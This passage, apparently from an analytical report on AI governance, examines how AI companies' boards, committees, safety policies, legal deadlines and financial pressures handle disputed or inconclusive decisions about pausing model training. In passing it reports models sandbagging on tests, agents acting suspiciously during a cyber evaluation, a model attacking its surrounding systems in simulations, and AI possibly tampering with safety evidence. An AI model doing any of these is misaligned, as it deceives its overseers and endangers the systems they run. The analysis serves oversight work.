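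Dissolving a company with a dangerous model may not be the safest outcome, because a buyer could acquire the model and resume training. The model's files are among the company's most valuable assets, and whoever winds up the company normally has to get a good price for them.

### A buy-sell clause with numbers

Lawyers call the buy-sell clause a Texas shootout or Russian roulette. Brooks and colleagues quote one from the Omnibus Financial Group. A member who wanted to end the partnership named a price, and the other had 30 days to buy the first member's share or sell their own at that price.

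Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, each own half of an AI venture that would be worth $250 million to either of them alone. Alder names a price for a half share.

| Alder's price | Birch's better choice | Alder ends up with | Birch ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | Buy | $100 million | $150 million |
| $125 million | Either | $125 million | $125 million |
| $150 million | Sell | $100 million | $150 million |

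Alder does best by naming a fair price, because Birch will take advantage of any other price. This works like letting one child cut a cake and the other choose a slice.

The arrangement fails to produce a fair price if one partner is short of money. If Birch can raise only $80 million within 30 days, Alder can name a price of $85 million. Birch then has to sell, and Alder gets the whole venture for $40 million less than a fair price.

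Better information is also an advantage. Suppose Birch runs the laboratory and knows whether its new model is ordinary or a breakthrough. Alder knows only that the venture has a three in four chance of being worth $250 million and a one in four chance of being worth $500 million. These odds and values come from Brooks and colleagues' experiment, but the unit, millions of dollars, is added here.

Alder's best price is still $125 million. If the model is ordinary, each partner gets $125 million. If it is a breakthrough, Birch buys Alder's half for $125 million and comes out with $375 million. On average Birch gets $187.5 million and Alder $125 million, although they own equal shares. Alder would do worse by naming $250 million to avoid selling a breakthrough too cheaply. Birch would then sell whenever the model was ordinary, leaving Alder with a venture worth only what it had paid for Birch's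 half, and Alder's average would fall to $62.5 million.

One remedy is to make the better-informed partner name the price. In Brooks and colleagues' model, this can lead to a fair price and a split of the gains in proportion to ownership. But contracts typically don't specify who names the price, and *Shotgun Mechanisms for Common-Value Partnerships* (Landeo and Spier, 2013) found, with support from experiments, that this omission produced unequal and inefficient outcomes.

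### Why partners rarely use the clause

Alder can do better by making a simple offer, which Birch may refuse, than by using the buy-sell clause. Suppose the deadlock reduces the venture's value by $100 million, to $150 million with an ordinary model or $400 million with a breakthrough. Alder offers slightly more than $75 million for Birch's half. With an ordinary model, Birch sells, because its half of the deadlocked venture is worth only $75 million. With a breakthrough, its half is worth $200 million, so Birch refuses and the deadlock continues. Alder averages about $181 million this way, compared with $125 million under the clause.

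The simple offer is better for Alder because the threat of staying deadlocked puts pressure on Birch. A buy-sell offer removes that threat, since the venture will have a single owner whatever Birch chooses. Alder may therefore prefer the simple offer, even though it has a one in four chance of prolonging the deadlock and a buy-sell offer would certainly end it.

Brooks and colleagues tested this on 116 students at the University of Alberta, using the same values and odds. In each round a student could offer to buy, offer to sell or make a buy-sell offer.

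| Who knew the venture's value | Simple offers | Deals that failed, low-value venture | Deals that failed, high-value venture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both partners | 91% to 94% | 14% | 16% |
| Only the partner receiving the offer | 84% | 24% | 51% |
| Only the partner making the offer | 62% to 72% | 26% | 39% |

Most students avoided the buy-sell offer, as the theory predicted, but they used it more than predicted. Some deals failed even when both sides knew everything, perhaps because students rejected offers they thought unfair. The students earned about $17 each from the game, could choose from only six prices and got one offer per round. Companies can negotiate for months, so the failure rates don't apply to them.

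Real partners also seem to avoid using the clause. Brooks and colleagues cite a survey in which all 33 responding members of an American property investment association had such clauses, and 82% said they rarely or never used them. The brewer Carlsberg had one in a Russian joint venture with Scottish & Newcastle. Instead of triggering it, Carlsberg joined Heineken in a takeover of Scottish & Newcastle, which sued, claiming this breached their agreement.

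Many partners include a harsh clause mainly to frighten each other into settling, so rare use may mean that it works. The survey can't confirm this, because the partners may have had few serious disputes or settled them with simple offers. When Brooks and colleagues extend their model to partners of unequal ability, the stronger and better-informed partner triggers the clause to extract value from the weaker one. Another drawback for an AI venture is that the clause settles who owns the model but not whether training should continue, and the richer partner could be the one that wants to go faster.

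### OpenAI's board and its safety committee

The best-known boardroom dispute in AI, at OpenAI in November 2023, was not a deadlock because the board had a clear majority. On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. The other two were Altman and Greg Brockman. But even a valid vote can fail if the people who have to carry it out refuse. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave, many of them for jobs that Microsoft was offering. Altman was back by the following Wednesday, and only one of the four directors who had removed him stayed on the board.

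In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) controlled by its nonprofit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware set conditions in return for not objecting. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can also halt a release that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) says the company's directors may consider only the mission, not investors' profits, when deciding safety and security issues.

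The committee had four members in late 2025, so it could split two to two, and the memorandum has no rule for a tie or a late decision. A tie blocks a release if the committee has to approve it, but lets the release go ahead if the committee has to order a halt. The memorandum mentions both powers, and the contract that should settle the matter isn't public. It's also unclear whether the approval right covers training runs.

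The committee has used its powers, according to court testimony by its chair, Zico Kolter, quoted by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the restructuring. Kolter said that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, that its requests for more data had delayed other models, and that nobody had resisted. This is his own account, and the dates and reasons remain unknown.

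Such a committee is less suited to an emergency. Its members are part-time, and the campaign group found no public evidence that the committee had its own staff. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by agents to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether anyone told the committee, which would have needed to know about the activity to halt it.

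The memorandum's one real tie-break gives the nonprofit's board the final decision when the nonprofit and the company disagree about the staff and resources the nonprofit needs. This safeguard would be stronger if the two boards were more independent. In September 2026, Kolter was still the only nonprofit director who didn't also sit on the company's board, although the agreement required a second such director within a year of the restructuring.

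If OpenAI ignored the committee, the attorneys general could go to court. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings told Delaware Public Media (2025) that she would sue if she had to. A judge can order a temporary halt within days, but only after someone has discovered the breach and prepared a case.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 with five trustees who have no financial stake in the company. The trust's main power is to choose some of Anthropic's directors, and the number it chooses was designed to grow to a majority. It doesn't vote on whether to train or release a model.

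If Anthropic's trustees disagree or act late, the current directors remain and any vacancy stays unfilled. The trust chose its first director in May 2024 and another a year later, so it can influence the company's direction over years but can't settle a dispute about a training run this weekend. If the company ignored an appointment, the trustees could go to court. Under the 2023 terms, a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic has since listed its shares, which makes it more important to know how large that majority must be.

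### The panel that was to rule on AGI

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest early investor, had a contract under which it would lose some of its rights to OpenAI's technology when OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, but nobody knew how to determine whether OpenAI had achieved it. In October 2025, the two companies agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI (Microsoft, 2025).

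A split or slow panel would have favoured Microsoft, because its rights continued until the panel confirmed the declaration. The companies limited this advantage with an end date. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a term under which Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. An end date is a good remedy for a panel that may never agree, although this one protected a commercial interest and wouldn't have paused any research.

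The panel has probably lost its purpose. The companies amended the deal in April 2026, and Microsoft (2026) says that OpenAI's payments to it now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison infers that the AGI clause no longer applies. The announcement doesn't mention the panel, so neither company has publicly confirmed that it has been dropped. The companies avoided the need for an answer by removing the question from their contract, but a committee facing a dangerous model can't do the same.

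### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each company promises four layers of oversight: internal controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

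None of these layers requires a training run or release to wait for the committee. If the committee ties on a motion to halt a model, the motion fails under the ordinary rule and the model stays in use. The model also stays in use if an auditor is late. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and no single testing method, so two companies could fix the same problem to very different standards.

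The first deadlines are also lenient. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed in December to hire an auditor by the end of the year and to "aim" for a board committee meeting by 31 January 2027, four months after the signing. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) says the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. The Federal Trade Commission might still bring a claim that a company deceived its customers if it publicly promised these controls and then ignored them, but that would come long after the decision.

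### What could work by Saturday morning

A casting vote is the only one of the seven devices that normally works within hours. Referral to executives could be as fast if the rule set a 9 p.m. deadline and named deputies for anyone who couldn't be reached. The executives might also disagree, so referral would need a casting vote or a default outcome as a backup.

An expert could decide within a day or two, but only if the company had appointed one in advance and given them access to its systems. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic on a much broader question, which gives a rough idea of how long an outsider might need when starting from nothing. The four organisations that already have access to OpenAI's systems would be better placed if OpenAI gave one of them the power to decide as well as to report. Mediation is too uncertain for an emergency, and a buy-sell clause, a custodian or dissolution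 would take far too long.

Even the fast ways of breaking a tie take time. In the meantime, joint ventures often keep operating under the last budget that both partners approved. This protects a brewery from losing sales while its owners argue, but in an AI company it would let a disputed training run continue. The rule that sends a tie to the executives at 5 p.m. should therefore also specify what happens to the run until they decide.

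## What AI developers' safety policies do when evidence is inconclusive or late

Such a rule could go in the safety policies that most large AI developers have published. Under these policies, the developer identifies dangerous abilities in advance, such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon, and sets a capability threshold for each. It then tests how close its models come to the thresholds, and requires stronger safeguards for any model that crosses one. Specialists usually review the results and make a recommendation, and senior executives decide. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that the policies it compares also set conditions for halting development and deployment if the safeguards are insufficient.

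All of this assumes that the tests produce a clear result in time. Sometimes they are inconclusive, or unfinished when the decision is due. Waiting helps if a test is unfinished but may not help if its result is unclear, so a policy needs a rule for each case.

### When a finished test settles nothing

An inconclusive determination is a risk assessment that can neither show that a model has crossed a threshold nor rule it out. Many tests are likely to produce one because they can support only one of those two conclusions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the company's legal duties, says that some tests can help rule out a dangerous ability but can't establish that a model has it.

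Suppose 100 of 1,000 models could carry out a serious cyberattack alone. A test gives a high score to 99 of them and also to 360 of the 900 harmless models. A model with a low score has only about a 0.2% chance of being dangerous, so the developer can reasonably clear it. A model with a high score has about a 22% chance of being dangerous, which doesn't prove that it is but is too high to ignore. As harmless models improve, more of them will get high scores, and the developer will be able to clear fewer of them using the test.

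A model might also deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. In that case, OpenAI's main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), calls for either a better test or a cautious estimate of the highest score the model could have reached.

When Anthropic was about to release Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it couldn't tell whether the model had crossed its threshold for stronger safeguards. In one trial, people planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored about 25% on average with only the internet and about 63% with the model's help. Since October 2024, Anthropic's policy had required it to show that a model was far enough below the threshold. Because it couldn't show this for Opus 4, Anthropic released the model with the stronger safeguards, known as ASL-3, which included filters against weapons questions and better protection against theft.

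The precaution didn't require a long delay because Anthropic had already been preparing those safeguards. It had also made the security requirement easier to meet. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that on 14 May 2025, eight days before the release, the company stopped requiring ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that the main danger came from large numbers of outside users, and that few employees could steal a model. That may be right, and the timing doesn't prove a motive. But a rule that requires safeguards when danger can't be ruled out protects people less if the company can weaken those safeguards just before the rule applies.

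OpenAI reports that it has also, as a precaution, "treated models as crossing a capability threshold" when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. This describes what the company has done and doesn't commit it to doing the same next time.

### Astra's 25 days of doubt

OpenAI's policy has two thresholds for hacking ability, High and Critical. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra was Critical.

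| Date in 2026 | Finding on Astra | What happened to the work |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Can't rule out Critical | OpenAI paused Astra activities that didn't meet new security controls and monitored all use of Astra as an agent |
| 18 August | Unchanged | Some training and testing continued under the strictest controls, but many jobs were still paused |
| 28 August | No new finding announced | OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra |
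| 1 September | Critical | OpenAI judged the safeguards good enough for release but held back some small experimental runs |
| 3 September | Critical | OpenAI released Astra |

OpenAI acted before it had proof. If it had waited, it could have spent another 25 days working on Astra under weaker controls. During the pause, it moved safety and alignment jobs into the new, more secure systems first.

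A set of demonstrations settled the question. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. In another test, it used two previously unreported flaws. A successful attack proves an ability in a way that a high score can't, though failure wouldn't have proved that Astra was harmless.

The ruling did not stop the large run or Astra's release. OpenAI announced it four days after restarting the run, in the same post as its conclusion that Astra was safe enough to release. The restart and the release depended on whether the safeguards were adequate, and most of the published evidence for them came from OpenAI's own tests. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to get forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulations based on the Hugging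 Face break-in, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time without its normal safeguards, and Astra never did. These are large improvements, but Astra still did not refuse about one in twelve of the hacking requests, which leaves those for other safeguards to catch.

OpenAI's written policy for a Critical model is stricter than what the company did in August. In 2025, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security standards suitable for such a model. The clause only requires OpenAI to specify the standards, so writing them down could be enough to end the halt. OpenAI had defined stronger security requirements by 18 August, which may have satisfied the clause. Its posts on 7 August, 18 August and 1 September don't mention the clause, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI thought it applied while the finding was uncertain.

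OpenAI was also rewriting the policy because models were approaching or reaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It makes sense to update old rules in light of new evidence, but it is hard to hold a company to either version when it rewrites them just as a model reaches the top threshold.

### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause

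In its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next danger level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

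Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, makes that promise conditional on what other companies do. Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on every developer. If it paused alone, it says, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. It concedes that this situation had not yet arisen but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

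Anthropic still commits to delaying work in two situations, both involving a model that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research.

| What Anthropic must believe | What it then promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
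| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make strong safety arguments | To delay as needed until its own protection is at least as good as theirs |

Doubt about competitors therefore favours continuing. Suppose "clear evidence" means 90% confidence, and Anthropic is 95% sure, for each of four rivals, that the rival isn't close to such a model. If the four judgments are independent, Anthropic can be only about 81% sure that none of the rivals is close, so the first promise doesn't apply. Anthropic admits that it will often know too little to tell whether one of these situations has arisen, and will then have to rely on its own judgement.

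Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, told *TIME* that the change suggested methods for assessing and reducing risk weren't keeping up with the models. He approved of the new emphasis on public risk reporting but worried that, without clear thresholds, danger could grow gradually with no single moment that set off an alarm. Another objection is that the new version no longer requires a pause when competition makes pausing difficult, which is when a promise to pause is most useful.

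Anthropic's argument is strongest if its rivals would continue and its research would make them safer. Outsiders can't easily verify either claim, and any leading company could make the same argument. Anthropic may still pause without the promise. It clarified in April that it remained free to do so whenever it thought fit, and its delay to pretraining in November suggests that it meant this. But a voluntary pause requires a decision, so the work would continue if the leadership were divided.

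Later versions added some outside scrutiny but did not restore the old promise. Version 3.2, in April, let Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4, in July, clarified the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic says this threshold has been difficult to define.

### What the two policies leave open

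The table compares version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy with OpenAI's 2025 safety policy and its 2026 legal framework.

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | "The CEO and RSO will make the ultimate determination" | Leadership "can approve or reject" the advisory group's recommendations |
| Does doubt count as crossing a threshold? | No general rule | It has in past cases, but the legal framework doesn't promise that it will |
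| What follows from a missed deadline? | No stated consequence for a late risk report | No stated consequence in the legal framework for a late review of a model's report |
| Does work continue meanwhile? | Yes, unless someone decides to stop it or a promise about competitors applies | Release waits for tests. Development may continue, but at Critical it halts until standards exist |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, shares the final decision with one other person, and the policy has no rule for a disagreement between them. If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on competitors posing similar risks, its board and the trust must also approve the risk report. This gives doubtful cases more scrutiny, but the policy doesn't specify what happens to a model already in use while the board and the trust deliberate.

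Anthropic considers its threshold for AI research crossed if AI could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also considers the threshold crossed if AI progress has doubled in speed, or the company expects it to, and automation is a plausible reason and further acceleration is likely. The wording of this second condition means Anthropic doesn't need proof that automation caused the doubling, but it does have to conclude that the doubling has happened or is coming.

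METR's October estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up ranged from below twofold to well above it. METR's comparison differs from the one in the policy, but a result like that could leave it unclear whether a model has crossed the policy's threshold. An outside review is required only if Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed this threshold and heavily redacts the risk report. If Anthropic can't reach a conclusion, the review remains optional unless the trust requests one.

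The other four companies' 2025 policies, which they may have revised since, handled doubt in different ways. Google DeepMind set alert levels below its real thresholds so that a model would trigger a response before becoming dangerous. When Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached an alert level for help with weapons of mass destruction, the company released it with extra precautions.

An alert level can also protect against late tests if it is far enough below the danger level. Suppose a model's score rises by 3 points a month and the company tests it every four months. The alert level must be at least 12 points below the danger level to catch the model in time. If a test might be a month late, the gap must be at least 15 points.

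Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. Because this is hard to prove, inconclusive evidence was more likely to leave a model below the threshold. Meta would stop developing a model above its highest threshold and would not release one at the level below. A leadership team could approve a release, demand safeguards or ask for more tests.

Microsoft gave the final decision to executive officers or their delegates, so a delegate could decide if an executive was absent. It promised to pause development and deployment if it found a risk that it couldn't sufficiently reduce.

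xAI used numerical limits for some risks. For example, it aimed to release a model only if it lied less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure. A number makes a clear result more likely, but a model that lies 49% of the time would pass, so a clear answer isn't necessarily a reassuring one.

### Tests and reports that arrive late

In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed a set of evaluations three days after its own deadline, and said that the risk had been minimal. In a new version of its policy published that month, it extended the normal interval between full assessments from three months to six. It said the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often instead of thoroughly. The delay probably did little harm, and the longer interval may have produced better tests, but a model can change a great deal in six months.

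A company can also meet a deadline by doing less testing. *The Washington Post* reported in 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of its GPT-4o model into about a week before a planned launch. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its staff. Missing the date would have meant postponing a public event, which gave the testers a strong reason to finish on time.

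Other companies have released models before publishing their safety documents. Google made an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and published the document describing its safety tests about three weeks later. xAI promised in February 2025 to finalise its safety policy within three months, but took about six. It released Grok 4, then its most capable model, after missing that deadline and before finalising the policy. The missed publication dates didn't stop either release, though they don't prove that either company had failed to test its model.

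Anthropic's current schedule allows similar gaps. It publishes a full risk report every three to six months, covering its models as of a date up to 30 days earlier. A model that customers start using the day after that date might therefore not appear in a full report for about seven months. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed. This requirement should cover the most worrying releases.

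Once Anthropic determines that a model used only by its staff poses significantly greater risks than earlier models, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. If its researchers remain unsure, the 30 days never start. A better rule would count the 30 days from the first day of internal use, or from the day someone first raised a serious doubt.

Outside reviewers don't delay a decision either. Anthropic's chief executive and the RSO approve a risk report before sending it to the board and the trust. Reviewers receive it within a week of that, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. A reviewer who finds a serious mistake could persuade the company to change its decision, but by then the model may have been in use for weeks. Anthropic hopes to have the review finished before the board and the trust see the report, and may later require this.

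### Making "no" the default with a safety case

A safety case could deal with both inconclusive and unfinished tests. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers have long used them in other dangerous industries. A developer makes a specific claim, breaks it into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. If a reviewer must accept the argument before work starts, the work does not start when evidence is weak or missing.

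A developer might claim, for example, that a model its staff use won't cause a catastrophe by sabotaging the company's research. At first, the developer could argue that the model isn't capable enough to do this. Anthropic expects that, as models improve, such an argument will also need evidence from monitoring, restricted access and tests of whether the model tends to deceive people. It warns that AI systems may eventually do much of the research behind these arguments, so reviewers would have to consider whether a model had tampered with the evidence.

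*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to developing a model, including training it, as well as deploying it. A safety case for training is harder to write because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. The developer could argue instead that the model won't be able to reach anything important, whatever abilities it gains. The developer could then update the argument at each checkpoint and stop training if the evidence no longer supported it.

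OpenAI reported in November 2026 that it had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. The company also considers it responsible to train its leading models without live internet access, because it can't yet rely fully on their alignment. It acknowledges that the new requirements slow releases, and cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it held back to meet its safety standards.

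How strict a safety case is depends on who reviews it, and reviewers sometimes accept weak arguments. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had failed to deal with the danger. The official inquiry, led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the contractor had presented the work as complete although about 40% of the hazards were still open and another 30% were unclassified. Many people involved had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. Under a strict default, the open hazards should have kept the case from passing, but people treated them as details to finish later.

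AI developers could make the same mistake more easily because they have no agreed standard for a strong argument. Anthropic concedes that companies may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and thinks outside bodies should eventually decide which arguments are adequate. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review from 2025, argued that OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk "isn't much of a commitment" because the policy barely specified how sure the company had to be that its safeguards worked.

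A company can reduce this problem by writing down, before it sees the results, what evidence would make it reject the argument. It can also pay someone to argue the other side. Neither step would guarantee a good decision, but reviewers would find it harder to lower the standard for a model they wanted to release.

### Legal deadlines for risk reports

Developers also face deadlines they didn't choose. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to the largest developers with the most powerful models. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they are complying with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

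| Duty | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Report on a new model | By the time it goes on the market, or up to 15 working days later with an interim report | By the time it is released |
| Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Routine updates | Developers of the most capable models review their reports every six months | A summary of risks from internal use every three months, or on another schedule given to the state |
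| The company's safety policy | Assess it at least every 12 months | Review it at least once a year and publish material changes within 30 days |

A late report doesn't automatically take a model off the market under either California's or Europe's rules. In California, the company risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If it expects to earn $5 million a day from a new model, it would lose more by delaying the release a day than by paying one such penalty. European fines can be much larger, up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but a regulator has to act first.

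The Code has a stricter rule for the decision to proceed. Its signatories agree to go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. An unfinished assessment should therefore stop the work, even though a late report need not. However, developers make that determination themselves, and regulators may not see the full reasoning until about three weeks after release.

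The six-month review also has exceptions. OpenAI won't consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if the model is considered similarly safe or safer, or if the company plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. The last exception saves work if the new model is released on time. If the release is delayed, customers could keep using the old model under an outdated report, so the exception should expire on the planned release date.

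## Money and contracts as a default to proceed

A company can have a rule to stop whenever it is unsure and still carry on, because somebody first has to admit to being unsure. Suppose the Friday committee adopts such a rule. Its members know that the company has leased the computers until March, that staff can start selling their shares in May, and that a customer expects the finished model in June. These facts give all five members a reason to call a worrying test result minor, even though none of them is evidence about the model. If the members do call it minor, the rule never applies.

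### Where the pressure comes from

The largest commitments are for computing capacity. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver, but once they do, an idle computer costs it about as much as a busy one. It would therefore save very little by stopping, unlike a developer that rented by the hour.

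Anthropic is committed to paying billions for compute, but its customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026) reports that 83% of revenue in the first half of 2026 depended on how much customers used the models. If a pause drove customers away, income would fall quickly while the bills continued. Anthropic warned investors that slower growth could leave it short of cash and more likely to default on its financing agreements, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

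A promised launch date can reduce safety work without anyone deciding to do less of it. Suppose a company promises a model in ten weeks and plans seven weeks of training and three of testing. If training runs two weeks over and the date doesn't move, the testers have one week left. Other teams may have built products that need the new model, so they will want to keep the date too. Anthropic depends heavily on recent models. Models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of its revenue in the last quarter before its prospectus, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

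Outside shareholders probably couldn't force Anthropic to resume training. Mint's *Explained* reports that Amazon, which has invested $13 billion, has no votes and no board seat. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely through a special class of share. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that the directors must also weigh the company's public purpose against shareholders' interests. Shareholders can still sell their shares, though, and a falling price makes it harder to raise money and keep staff.

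Employees who own shares feel that pressure personally. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* counts about 23 dates or events that could free existing shareholders to sell. An employee who can sell in May has a reason not to raise a doubt in April that would delay a model, although a serious accident could hurt the share price more than a delay would. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, it put at risk a planned sale of staff shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. The sale gave staff a financial reason to want him back, in addition to their other reasons.

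### What six weeks might cost

Anthropic hasn't published the cost of its six-week delay to pretraining. A rough estimate has to combine published figures with guesses.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Payments due in the year after 30 September 2026 | $70.7 billion | Anthropic's amended filing |
| Share of computing for training, research and internal use | 66% | Estimate for the first half of 2026 |
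| Share of that for the delayed run | 25% | Assumption |
| Share of the run's computers left idle | 20% | Assumption |
| Third-quarter revenue | $16.8 billion | Press report |
| Extra revenue from the new model | 20% | Assumption |
| Revenue left after serving costs, partner fees and marketing | 66% | Estimate for the first half of 2026 |

The payment figures come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), the quarterly revenue from Mowshowitz, and both estimates from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The calculation also assumes that all the payments are for computing and are spread evenly over the year, that the model's release is delayed by the same six weeks, and that no customer leaves permanently.

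On these figures, Anthropic pays about $1.36 billion a week for computing. The delayed run's share is about $225 million a week, so leaving a fifth of the run's computers idle for six weeks wastes about $270 million. Revenue is about $1.29 billion a week, and a 20% rise would add $258 million a week. After costs, six weeks of that increase is worth about $1.02 billion. In total, the delay costs roughly $1.3 billion, or $31 million a day.

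The estimated cost depends heavily on these guesses. If the new model would raise revenue by only 5% and no computers stand idle, the cost falls to about $260 million. If it would double revenue and all the run's computers stand idle, the cost is about $6.5 billion. It seems unlikely that many computers would stand idle, because Mynavi News reports that smaller-scale research continued, and Tom's Hardware quotes Anthropic as saying that customers want more computing than it has. Anthropic could use spare machines to serve them.

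Suppose a delay costs $1.3 billion and makes an accident that would do $50 billion of harm less likely. The delay is worth the money if it cuts the chance of the accident by at least 2.6 percentage points. But if the company would bear only $5 billion of the harm, the delay is worth it to the owners only if it cuts the chance by at least 26 points. An honest and competent finance department could therefore recommend carrying on when a delay would be better for everyone else.

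### Defending an earlier decision

Even people with no shares to sell may find it hard to stop a project they started. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment, where people put more into a failing course of action because they chose it. Unlike status quo bias, it depends on who made the original choice.

In Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), 240 business students played the part of a company's financial vice-president. Half of them chose which of two divisions should get $10 million for research and development. The other half read that somebody else had made the choice. All of them then learned how the chosen division had performed, and they split another $20 million between the two divisions.

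| Who made the first choice | Average given after good results | Average given after bad results |
|---|---|---|
| The student | $9.2 million | $13.1 million |
| Somebody else | $8.4 million | $8.9 million |

People who had chosen the struggling division themselves gave it about $4 million more than people who had not. Both groups saw the same bad results, so any real need for money can't explain the difference. Staw's explanation was that those who had chosen the division wanted to show they had been right all along.

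The students were spending imaginary money, but later research broadly supports the finding. A meta-analysis by Sleesman and colleagues (2012) supported most of the causes that researchers had proposed, including responsibility for the first decision and money already spent, though many of the studies it combined also used hypothetical decisions. A study of real lending at 132 Californian banks by Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997) found that banks recognised more of their bad loans after senior managers had left. This suggests that newcomers found it easier to admit someone else's mistake, but the evidence is not conclusive because the banks that replaced their managers may have differed in other ways.

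An AI company could easily apply the lesson by not letting the executive who launched a training run cast the deciding vote on whether to stop it. She knows the project best, so the committee should still hear from her.

### The night before Challenger

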